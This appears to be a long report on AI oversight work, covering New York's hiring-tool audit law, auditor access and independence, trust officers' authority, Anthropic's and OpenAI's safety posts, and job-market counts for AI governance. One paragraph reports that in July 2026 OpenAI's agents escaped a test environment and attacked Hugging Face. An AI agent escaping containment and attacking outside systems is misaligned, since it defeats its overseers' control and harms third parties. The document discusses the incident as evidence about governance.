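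The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI and describes the accord as voluntary, with no legal force. The structure resembles financial auditing, where a committee of directors normally deals with the external auditor so that she does not depend on the managers whose figures she checks. The law requires listed companies to keep this arrangement, whereas a company that signed the accord can abandon it.

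### New York City's test of compulsory audits

New York City had already made audits compulsory for one use of AI. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

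The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 125 of 500 men (25 per cent) and 80 of 400 women (20 per cent), the women's impact ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.25, or 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

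For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results chose not to publish.

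Enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints in about two years. Applicants seldom know that software ranked them, so a system that relies on complaints will detect few violations. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

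New York's experience supports the Business Software Alliance's view that legislators should clearly define what needs auditing. It also supports having a public register and a regulator who checks, because the city had no list of approved auditors or of employers with a duty to publish. Illinois has an easier task because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they would find it hard to claim that the law does not apply to them.

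### Limited access

An auditor can judge only what she can examine. Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who dealt with the New York law. *Auditing Work* reports that auditors had great difficulty obtaining data from employers and from the vendors of hiring tools. An employer often rents its tool and may not hold the records an auditor needs. The lift company would be in the same position with the supplier of its language model.

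*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) makes the technical case for giving auditors more access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs, as with the 300 questions. With white-box access she can also examine the model's internal workings, which lets her search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and she can retrain the model slightly to see whether this brings out a hidden dangerous ability. The paper also recommends giving auditors documents about the model's data, development and earlier tests, because these help them decide where to look.

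Developers have reasons to refuse auditors some kinds of access. Giving more people copies of a valuable model increases the risk of theft, and the developer's documents contain trade secrets. An auditor can reduce these risks by working on the developer's machines, although the developer can then watch her work and might infer what she is looking for.

AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, but it requires them to report any material gaps, which at least warns readers of the report. In November 2026, a group of experts advising Newsom proposed a stronger remedy. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the group's recommendations would give licensed verifiers sufficient access to large developers' models and have them send unredacted findings to the state. The recommendations would need new legislation. They also don't specify how much access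 is "sufficient", which developers and auditors are most likely to disagree about.

### Payment by the audited firm

The lift company chooses and pays its auditor, who would like to be hired again next year. California's laws remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as a fee that depends on the verdict, but a dissatisfied company can still choose a more lenient auditor. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his remark alongside the November recommendations, which include licences that the state could revoke from verifiers who lack independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers, who now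 hire their own.

The best evidence for that second idea comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited then reduced their emissions.

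Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of assigning the auditors from the effect of rechecking their work. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than putting a probe in the same chimney a week later, because the developer may have updated the model or a second auditor may judge the same answers differently. A state copying the Gujarat scheme could require developers to keep a copy of each audited version and auditors to save their questions and scoring rules, so that someone else could run them again.

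## What does an AI trust officer do?

An auditor can report that two prompt changes lacked approval, but someone at the lift company has to decide what to do about it. In some firms that person is a trust officer, who is accountable for whether the firm's AI systems are safe and reliable enough for the people who depend on them.

The job goes by several titles. A chief trust officer is usually a senior executive who covers security and privacy as well as AI and spends much of her time reassuring customers. Capps's trust director would vouch for what AI systems produce. A responsible AI lead tends to work with product teams on problems such as unfair or harmful output. An AI governance lead runs the policies, approvals and records through which a firm decides which AI to build or use. A chief AI officer mainly promotes the use of AI, although some also write the rules for it. Firms apply these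 titles loosely, so two people with the same title may do quite different work.

An AI trust officer's work has three duties. The officer may set rules, for example that no AI system at the lift company can move a lift car without a technician's consent. She may approve or stop a particular release. She may also answer to people outside the firm, such as a hospital group that wants to know why a lift malfunctioned, or a regulator who asks for records.

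Each of an AI trust officer's duties requires a different kind of authority. To set rules, she needs the chief executive's backing. To answer a regulator honestly, she needs access to the records and permission to disclose bad news. To stop a release, she needs power over a manager who has already promised it to customers, and this is the power firms are least willing to give her. A chief AI officer also has a conflict of interest, because she might have to stop a system that her own targets require her to introduce. At Mastercard, the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair the review council, according to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2025).

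### One approval from start to finish

Suppose the lift company's service department wants an AI agent that reads the fault codes of a stopped lift and restarts it remotely if the fault is minor. Each restart would save a mechanic a visit.

The service director first enters the agent in the company's inventory of AI systems. The entry lists the agent's owner, the supplier of its model, the data it reads, the lifts it covers and what it may do without a person's consent. The trust officer needs the power to make people register their systems, because a team in a hurry will skip the form. To enforce this, the purchasing department can refuse to pay an AI supplier, and the IT department can refuse access to the lift network, until the entry exists.

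The next step is the risk assessment. The IAPP found that firms often add questions about AI to their existing privacy forms. A privacy form would probably miss the danger here, because the agent handles hardly any personal data but can move a lift. So a safety engineer tests the agent on the records of 400 past stoppages. In 100 of them the fault involved the doors or brakes, and the agent should have left the lift for a mechanic. In one of those 100 cases, it would have restarted the lift. The company has about 1,250 door and brake stoppages a month, so at that rate the agent would wrongly restart 12 or 13 lifts. With only 100 cases, the true monthly number could be anywhere from less than one to nearly 70. The officer needs the authority to demand a test like this from someone outside the service department, and to see the raw results.

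She then requires an ordinary program, separate from the model, to block any remote restart when the fault code concerns doors or brakes. If the fault codes are right, this removes most of the danger whatever the model does. For the first three months the agent may work only on 200 lifts in office buildings, and for the first month a technician must confirm each restart. These conditions take up the service department's time and money, so she needs the authority to impose them, or at least to make the director take his objections to the chief executive.

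At sign-off, the service director accepts the risk, because his department runs the agent and benefits from it. The safety engineer confirms that the blocking program works, and the trust officer confirms that the project meets the company's rules and her conditions. If the release system will not publish the agent until all three have signed, the trust officer can stop the launch by withholding her signature. If the system requires only the director's signature, she has to persuade someone to intervene, and she may hear about the launch too late.

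After the launch, the trust officer monitors the agent. The company has agreed to switch it off if more than 5 per cent of the lifts it restarts stop again within a day. By the sixth week, 9 of 120 have done so, which is 7.5 per cent. The service director wants to wait for more data. He has a fair argument, because nine or more repeat stoppages would occur about 15 per cent of the time even if the true rate were exactly 5 per cent. But passengers bear the risk while he waits. The trust officer needs direct access to the figures and the power to switch the agent off while they argue.

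Suppose the department fixes the agent and restarts the trial. A hospital group wants the agent on 30 lifts immediately because its mechanics are on strike. The conditions allow only office buildings, so the director asks for an exception. The officer records the reason, any extra safeguards, an end date and the name of the person who accepts the risk. She should be able to refuse the exception, and the director should be able to appeal to the chief executive in writing. Exceptions can gradually replace the rule, so the officer also needs the right to report them to the board without anyone's permission, for example if 12 of the year's 30 releases went out under one.

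### Who does this work now

In spring 2024, more than 670 people from 45 countries and territories answered the IAPP's annual governance survey, which included 25 questions about AI governance. The IAPP published the results in April 2025 (Treasury & Risk, 2025) with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and added case studies of seven companies. There seems to be no 2026 edition, so the figures come from before most firms had AI agents to govern.

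Of the respondents, 77 per cent said that their organisation was working on AI governance. The share was close to 90 per cent among organisations that used AI and 30 per cent among those that did not. "Working on" could mean anything from a draft policy to a full department, and only 39 per cent had a committee that dealt with AI. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025), who wrote the report, also list the departments that most often have primary responsibility:

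| Department | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% |
| IT | 17% |
| Data governance | 10% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% |
| Security | 5% |

These figures support the view that existing professions are absorbing the work, at least in governance. They are weaker evidence about engineering firms, because the IAPP represents privacy professionals and its survey probably reached privacy departments more easily than safety engineers. Respondents were also asked which functions would become more involved in AI governance. The published answers cover 15 named functions, including marketing and human resources, but not quality assurance or product safety, so a lift company whose quality department handled AI would have had to choose "other".

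The respondents also said what made the work difficult:

| Obstacle to AI governance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies | 49% |
| Poor understanding of compliance obligations | 49% |
| Unclear expectations for AI | 39% |
| Too few resources for the work required | 37% |
| No representation at senior levels | 35% |
| Budget constraints | 32% |
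| Shortage of qualified AI professionals | 31% |
| Lack of board support | 10% |

Boards seem to approve of AI governance more often than they give its staff senior positions. Of the respondents, 18 per cent thought their AI governance budget was sufficient and 64 per cent thought it was insufficient. Even among organisations that spent between $1 million and $4.9 million, 55 per cent called the budget insufficient. Ten of 671 respondents said they would need no more staff in the next 12 months, though some of the others may not have known. People who work in a field usually want more colleagues, so this is weak evidence of how many officers firms will hire.

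Among respondents whose privacy department led AI governance, 67 per cent were confident that their organisation could comply with the European Union's AI Act, compared with 52 per cent of all respondents. Many of them may have been privacy staff rating their own department, and the survey did not check whether the organisations complied. Its published findings also do not show how often anyone responsible for AI governance had stopped a release.

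### Two officers at AI developers

Two leading AI developers have created senior safety posts with written duties. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI has had a head of preparedness, though it is unclear whether that post still exists. Both deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, so they are much narrower than a trust officer's job at an ordinary firm.

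Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, gives the officer six duties. The officer proposes updates to the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The officer also deals with reports of possible breaches, decides how to interpret the rules in doubtful cases, and oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources.

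Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a risk report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the officer, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

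The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Read literally, it requires both to agree, so her refusal should block the plan. But she is an employee, and the policy does not specify whom she reports to or who can dismiss her. A chief executive who wanted to go ahead might replace her or press her to change her mind.

The two of them cannot decide alone when a major part of the case for proceeding is that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risk. In that case, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. The board must also approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust, so the chief executive cannot change it on his own.

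The rules the officer enforces are also less firm than before. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current version commits the company to delaying its work only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors, though it can still pause at any time. The officer's case is weaker when she has to argue from her own judgement because she can't point to a broken commitment.

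Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold to have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" to have them during development as well.

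The head of preparedness supplies much of the evidence for those decisions. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, seeking someone to lead the technical strategy and execution of the framework, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported. The post sat within the Safety Systems team and paid up to $555,000 a year plus equity, according to CIOL's *OpenAI seeks Head of Preparedness as AI risks move center stage* (2025). A head of preparedness who objected to a launch could try to persuade the advisory group, but the leadership would make the final decision.

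| | Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | Head of preparedness (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duties | The safety policy itself | A job advert |
| Main work | Approve decisions and oversee the policy | Lead the technical work behind the framework |
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive and the officer | The company's leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
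| If the officer objects | No written rule, though the policy implies that both must agree | Leadership decides |
| Role of the board | Hears of decisions, and must approve those that rest heavily on comparison with other companies' models | A committee oversees decisions |

The OpenAI post has been unstable. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that one head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to other work in the company, and that OpenAI put safety governance under the advisory group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. A later head, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) reports that he now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI dissolved his team at the end of July 2026 to concentrate on its main products.

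OpenAI disputes this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." But OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that different senior staff now lead the work on different risks. OpenAI says its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together. The new arrangement may bring more expertise to each subject, but it is harder to tell who would object if several moderate risks added up to a serious one.

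### Can the officer stop a launch?

One objection to the post is that a company can appoint a trust officer to give the appearance of control. Customers and regulators assume that she could have stopped a dangerous product, when she could only advise the executives who wanted to sell it. The post may then be worse than none, because it reassures outsiders and gives the executives someone to blame. The IAPP figures on missing senior representation and limited budgets fit this objection, as does the limited independence of second-line staff in the three lines model.

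OpenAI's reorganisation strengthens the objection. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. By August, OpenAI again had a head of safety, and it also had a vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese. If the head of safety reports to Glaese, as the titles suggest, a safety concern about a new model goes first to an executive who is also responsible for building it.

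Defenders can reply that an officer has influence without a veto. A written objection puts pressure on the executive who overrules it, since directors, auditors and courts may read it later. She also does much of her work before anyone considers stopping a launch, as when the lift company's officer insisted on a program to block restarts after door faults. A veto also has drawbacks. If she alone decides what is safe, the service director may stop thinking about safety, and teams may avoid telling her about their projects.

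Companies sometimes stop work over safety concerns. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then announced that it would rewrite its framework and hold back training runs that did not meet stricter requirements. Glaese said that people would be unable to proceed for as long as that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews before each stage of a model's development and use, with the advisory group and the board committee still in place. OpenAI had also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases show that a company's leaders can stop work after a serious incident, but not that a safety officer could have stopped it beforehand against the leaders' wishes.

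Whether the objection holds for a given company depends largely on three conditions, one of which is the reporting line. An officer who reports to the head of the service department has to oppose the person who sets her pay. Reporting to the chief executive is better, but he may want the launch just as much. She is safest if she can speak to the board directly and only the board can dismiss her, as with the head of internal audit in many companies.

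The officer could also have a veto, or something close to it. The lift company could require her signature for every high-risk release and let the chief executive overrule her only in writing, with a copy to the board the same day. He would keep the final decision but could not overrule her without the board knowing. Anthropic's policy comes close to a veto on paper, because the officer shares the decision with the chief executive, but it would be clearer if it specified what happens when they disagree.

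The officer also needs a budget, because otherwise she can judge only the evidence that the service department chooses to give her. To hold the restart agent to the same 1 per cent limit as the mechanics' assistant, she would again need about 300 test cases with no failures, this time covering door and brake faults. At half an hour per case, preparing them would take an engineer 150 hours, or about four weeks. Safeguards can cost far more. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. An officer who has to ask the product team to pay for tests and safeguards will often be told that they can wait.

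A customer can test an officer's authority by asking when she last refused a release and what happened next. If she has never refused one, she may be powerless, or teams may fix their problems before they come to her. The customer should therefore also ask for examples of conditions she imposed and times she was overruled. A small engineering firm may not need to create new powers. If the lift company's quality manager can already hold back a release, the company could require the trust officer's signature alongside his.

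## How many of these jobs exist?

Most published figures on AI oversight come from job adverts, payroll records or estimates of market size, none of which measures the work directly. If the lift company adds a trust officer's duties to its quality manager's job, somebody does the new work but no new job appears in any statistics. Renaming the quality manager "head of AI trust" adds a new job to the statistics, although little has changed.

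### How to read the figures

Researchers can count adverts by job title or by the skills employers mention. Suppose the lift company advertises for a test engineer and lists the evaluation of language models among ten duties. A count of AI titles would miss this advert, so title counts tend to understate how much of the work goes on. A count of AI skills would include it even if the engineer will spend only one day a month on evaluation, so skill counts tend to overstate how many people do the work for a living.

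Counting adverts also makes a growing job look larger than it is, because employers advertise to fill new posts as well as to replace leavers. Suppose 1,000 people work as release managers and stay four years on average, so employers replace 250 of them a year. Suppose the number of AI governance specialists grows from 100 to 300 in the same year. Employers must hire 200 people for the growth and about 50 to replace leavers, again 250 in total. If every advert stays online for six weeks, a search on any one day will find about 29 adverts for each job, although there are on average five times as many release managers.

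Some adverts never lead to a hire, and others lead to a different job from the one advertised. Cory Hymel, head of research at the technical staffing company Andela, describes firms that hire data scientists and then ask them to build agents, according to IT Brew's *The tech industry is inventing roles faster than companies can name them*.

Growth rates exaggerate the importance of jobs that are still rare. Start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American investor, had 63 adverts for forward-deployed engineers, up from four a year earlier, according to Mint. That is a rise of 1,475 per cent, but only 59 adverts.

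Many of the firms that publish these figures sell recruitment, training or AI software, and they gain when employers believe that a skill is scarce. Their counts may be accurate, but they choose which ones to publicise, and a growth rate of several hundred per cent attracts more attention than a count of a few dozen adverts. Surveys of managers, such as the software company Box's survey of British IT leaders, are less direct evidence of jobs than adverts are, because a manager who expects to need governance staff may never get the budget for them.

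### AI governance in privacy jobs

The most detailed evidence on AI governance comes from adverts for privacy jobs. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, collected 2,254 American adverts from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept the 1,143 that had a privacy-related term in the title and described privacy duties in the text.

The phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in 51 per cent of these adverts, but only 68 job titles, or 6 per cent, included "AI". In several cases the employer had added AI to an existing post, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance", which is a job for a privacy lawyer who will also deal with AI.

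The researchers then used software to sort the adverts into 18 groups by the similarity of their text. They found no single group for AI governance. AI appears among the distinguishing words of three groups: risk monitoring for AI models (3.9 per cent of the adverts), legal governance of AI (under 2 per cent) and data governance (4.9 per cent). Yener and colleagues conclude that employers often build AI governance into existing privacy jobs, though some dedicated jobs also exist.

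The conclusion about privacy jobs is reasonable, but the study provides little evidence about AI governance as a whole. As the researchers acknowledge, their sample excluded adverts for AI governance managers that did not mention privacy. They also did not compare privacy adverts with others, so the 51 per cent may partly reflect how often employers now mention AI in any professional advert. The phrase could also come from a sentence about the employer's products.

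The study also shows that a profession can have many different job titles. Privacy has specialist certificates and a large professional association, yet Yener and colleagues found 22 families of titles, and the largest, privacy counsel, had only 59 adverts. Employers asking for a qualification may be a better sign of a profession. The adverts mentioned the best-known privacy certificate, the Certified Information Privacy Professional, 373 times and the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate 16 times. By that measure, AI governance had barely begun to separate from privacy in mid-2025, though the AI certificate is much newer.

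A count of trust officers can include people who do a different job. One group of adverts in the study is labelled "data stewardship", but its distinguishing words include "trust", "fiduciary", "insurance", "estate" and "asset". These words suggest adverts for bank staff who administer family trusts, a job that banks have long called trust officer. The group contains only about 11 adverts, so it hardly affects the study's results, but such adverts would distort a search for "trust officer" across the whole labour market much more.

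The pattern may extend to security. Yener and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Graham that compared several countries and found that employers were adding AI skills to existing cybersecurity jobs.

### The fastest-growing IT job

The AI Workforce Consortium, the group led by Cisco that ranked AI risk and governance specialists first for growth among 50 IT jobs, used adverts from the G7 countries between July 2024 and June 2025. The data came from the jobs site Indeed and from Cornerstone, which sells training software, according to Techitup Middle East. Fierce Network's *New ICT jobs report reflects demand for more AI skills, experience* gives the growth rates of the top five:

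| Job | Growth |
|---|---|
| AI risk and governance specialist | 234% |
| Natural language processing engineer | 186% |
| AI or machine learning engineer | 145% |
| AI business consultant | 134% |
| AI infrastructure engineer | 124% |

The ranking does not show which job employs the most people, because it compares growth rates. If there had been 100 adverts for governance specialists and 10,000 for AI engineers at the start, growth of 234 per cent would mean 334 adverts for governance specialists at the end, and growth of 145 per cent would mean 24,500 for AI engineers. These starting numbers are invented, but governance specialists probably did start from a much lower base.

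The consortium also found that demand for AI governance skills rose by 150 per cent and for AI ethics skills by 125 per cent, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. Governance job titles grew to 3.3 times their earlier number, while mentions of governance skills grew to 2.5 times theirs. If the two measures are comparable, dedicated jobs would account for a larger share of demand than before. This is some of the better evidence for a separate occupation, although it depends on how the consortium decided which adverts were for governance specialists.

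Another of the consortium's results changed as journalists repeated it. IT-Online reports that 78 per cent of the job roles it analysed include AI skills, which would be 39 of the 50. eWeek's headline, *78% of ICT Job Postings in G7 Countries Expect AI Skills*, applies the percentage to adverts instead. These claims are very different, because a researcher might count network engineering as a job that includes AI skills even if only one in ten adverts for network engineers mentioned AI.

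The consortium's members have a commercial interest in the results. Cisco's *The AI Workforce Consortium* lists among them Indeed and Cornerstone, which supplied the data, as well as Microsoft, Google and the education company Pearson. Together they aim to train 130 million people over the next decade. Their interest probably affects the emphasis on missing skills more than the order of the ranking, since most of them would gain as much from demand for AI engineers as for governance specialists.

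### New work under old titles

The staffing company Andela studied 47,101 software adverts that Fortune 500 companies posted between March and May. About 4 per cent (1,832) were for AI engineers and machine learning engineers, and 53 per cent of those asked for technical skills that belong to two other established jobs. Hymel told IT Brew that the two titles were among the most ambiguous in use, and that companies were hiring for new kinds of work but "calling it…old roles".

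If he is right, a lack of adverts for a job title is weak evidence that nobody does the work. But the claim is hard to check, because a researcher has to decide which skills make a software engineering advert an AI evaluation job, and different definitions will give different counts. Andela also profits when employers conclude that they need help to describe and fill their jobs.

The new jobs Andela identified mostly involve building. The "LLM application engineer", for example, works between AI engineering and software architecture. The closest to oversight is the "MLOps pipeline engineer", who turns a trial of an AI system into something the whole firm can use and adds safeguards. At the lift company, she would extend the mechanics' assistant from one depot to all of them. The company might still hire her as a software engineer.

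Other employers give each job its own title. Gibson (2026) reports in *Human-AI collaboration hiring accelerates as industries redesign work* that the research firm GlobalData found continued growth in adverts mentioning collaboration between people and AI in the second quarter of 2026. The article lists 16 adverts, each from a different employer and with a different title. Several include oversight duties. Cellebrite, which makes software for investigators, wanted an "R&D Director, GenAI Enablement" to introduce coding agents with governance and quality checks. The insurer Chubb wanted a vice president to define which work employees would keep and which they would delegate to agents.

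All 16 of GlobalData's examples are jobs for directors, vice presidents or similarly senior managers. GlobalData chose them and the article gives no total, so the examples do not show how common such jobs are. They suggest that some firms see supervising agents as part of a senior manager's job of redesigning a department, and so would not advertise for "agent supervisors".

Combining different sources can also distort skill counts. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, which reported a sharp rise in AI skills after 2021, pooled 12 public datasets with adverts from an online service for humanitarian jobs. Some of the datasets cover ordinary jobs in a single region or industry, such as European healthcare, and three cover only AI and machine learning jobs. Suppose AI skills appear in 10 of every 1,000 ordinary adverts and 300 of every 1,000 adverts for AI jobs. If the 2019 sample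 contains only ordinary adverts and half of the 2024 sample comes from the AI datasets, the rate rises from 10 to 155 per 1,000 even if no employer has changed its requirements. The real increase after 2021 is probably large, but a pooled sample measures it poorly.

### Growth in internal audit

Payroll data avoid some of these problems because they cover people who have a job. Pave, which sells pay data and software to employers, analysed more than 9,000 companies and published its findings in Mediabistro's *The AI boom's quiet hiring spree*. The table gives Pave's percentages as people per 10,000 employees.

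| Function | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit (since October 2023) | 5.7 | 8.9 | 56% |
| Data governance (July 2025 to January 2026) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 83% |
| Information security operations | 14 | 24 | 71% |

Pave attributes the growth to AI. It argues that boards and regulators increasingly expect companies to show how an AI-influenced decision was made, which creates work for internal auditors. It also argues that all three functions grew faster in the second half of 2025, when firms moved from AI trials to large-scale use. Pave found that internal auditors' share of hiring reached 0.129 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, above the trend of 0.112 per cent.

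But the data cover every internal auditor, including those who check expense claims and stock records, and do not show how many examine AI. The timing also fits less well than Pave suggests, because its figures show an almost continuous rise in internal audit since October 2023, well before most firms relied on AI for important decisions.

The increase could have other causes. Companies preparing to sell shares to the public often set up internal audit departments, so more such companies among the 9,000 would raise the average. The share can also rise without hiring. A company with 100,000 employees and 57 internal auditors would go from 5.7 to 8.9 auditors per 10,000 employees if it kept the auditors and cut its total staff to about 64,000. Few companies shrank that much, but smaller cuts could account for part of the increase. Pave's hiring figures suggest that firms also recruited auditors.

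If AI does explain much of the growth, companies are meeting the need by hiring more people into an existing profession, internal audit. Pave found that experienced recruits in internal audit earned a premium of about 14 per cent. In data governance, senior recruits earned a premium of around 10 per cent while entry-level recruits got none, so companies seem to want people who already know the work.

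### Britain's 12,500 people in AI assurance

Supporters of AI governance also say it creates jobs, as Bhavnani (2026) does for Britain in *Governance is driving the UK's next wave of jobs*. The main official estimate, in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), is that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, employed 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. That estimate draws on an economic analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics.

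The firms fall into four groups:

| Group | Firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

Specialised companies and AI developers account for 96 per cent of the workforce. The other 215 firms therefore employ about 500 people in AI assurance, an average of two to three each. That seems low for a group that presumably includes large accounting and consulting firms, though DSIT may have counted only part of their staff or classified them differently.

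The estimate does not show how many people work for independent assessors, but economic value allows a rough guess. The 84 specialised companies produce £0.36 billion of the market's £1.01 billion. If every employee in the market produced the same value, these companies would employ about 4,500 people, an average of 53 each. This may be too many, since DSIT describes them as mostly very small, small or medium-sized businesses. Most of the remaining 8,000 or so people would work for companies that build AI, where they may be assessing their own employer's products.

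Not all 12,572 people have an oversight job, either. The firms supply advice, training and software as well as assessments, so their staff may include trainers, programmers and salespeople. The estimate also leaves out charities, universities and research organisations. It would miss the lift company's test engineer as well, because her employer makes lifts and does not supply AI assurance to others.

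The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 companies and rounds the workforce to 12,500, but also mentions "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". It credits the 161 to the same November 2024 analysis, so the gap between 161 and 524 does not reflect market growth. No combination of the four groups adds up to 161. The number probably rests on a narrower definition, perhaps one that excludes foreign companies operating in Britain or firms whose main business is something else.

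An earlier count covers only specialised companies. A government study of the AI sector in 2023 found 17, and a second study found 84 a year later. DSIT treats this as evidence of rapid growth. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search, because the earlier study surveyed the whole AI industry and the later one looked specifically for assurance.

The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study 2024* put AI-related employment in Britain at 86,139 in 2024. The assurance workforce would equal about 15 per cent of that, or one assurance worker for every six or seven people in AI. The two studies used different methods, and the larger figure may leave out some assurance staff. Still, the ratio would be high for a young industry, which suggests that the assurance estimate uses a broad definition.

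People still quote the figure as the market changes. In June 2026, techUK, which represents technology companies, repeated "over 12,000 people" in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. It added that the sector had no agreed framework of competencies and no clear career paths. The UK government also found it unclear what combination of skills the work requires. Without a definition of the job, an estimate can count only the staff of certain firms, not AI assurance professionals.

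Forecasts for the market vary even more. In 2024 DSIT said it could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later the UK government said it could pass £18.8 billion by the same year if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow about 18 per cent a year to reach the lower figure and about 30 per cent to reach the higher one. Neither is a forecast of jobs, and both come from a government that wants the industry to grow.

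### Which jobs have a title of their own

The proposed jobs leave very different traces in these figures and in the adverts described earlier:

| Job | As a title | As a skill or duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance or risk specialist | Small but growing fast | Common in privacy adverts |
| Chief AI officer | Increasingly popular, according to Mint, which gives no count | Not usually a separate skill |
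| AI auditor | Individual adverts | Possibly part of the growth in internal audit |
| Prompt engineer | Rare | Common in adverts for other technical jobs |
| AI ethicist | A few adverts | Growing, according to IT-Online |
| Evaluation engineer | Some adverts, often under other titles | Mentioned in 56% of one sample of AI engineer adverts |
| Agent supervisor | Hardly at all | Part of some senior managers' jobs, and of developers' daily work |
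| Trust officer | Hardly at all, except in banking | Part of privacy, legal and compliance work |

AI governance is the strongest candidate for a new occupation, because it has a recognisable title and employers have increasingly advertised for it. But the privacy study found many more adverts that mentioned AI than adverts with AI in the title. A large company may hire one governance specialist to write the rules and expect ten existing employees to apply them.

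The lack of agent supervisors is weaker evidence, because the privacy and consortium data end by August 2025, before long-running agents came into everyday use. Also, most developers who run many coding agents were already developers before the agents arrived, and a firm doesn't need to advertise a job that its own staff have gradually taken on. A count from late 2026 might show more supervisors, particularly if firms begin to hire people from outside to watch agents that handle customers' orders or payments.

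None of the counts above separates testers from other staff. A more useful figure for engineering firms would be the share of QA adverts that ask for experience of testing AI, tracked over several years. If that share rose while the number of QA jobs held steady, testers would probably be taking on the work. If QA adverts fell while adverts for evaluation engineers rose, employers might be replacing one job with the other or only changing the title.

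## Which laws, standards and certificates define the work?

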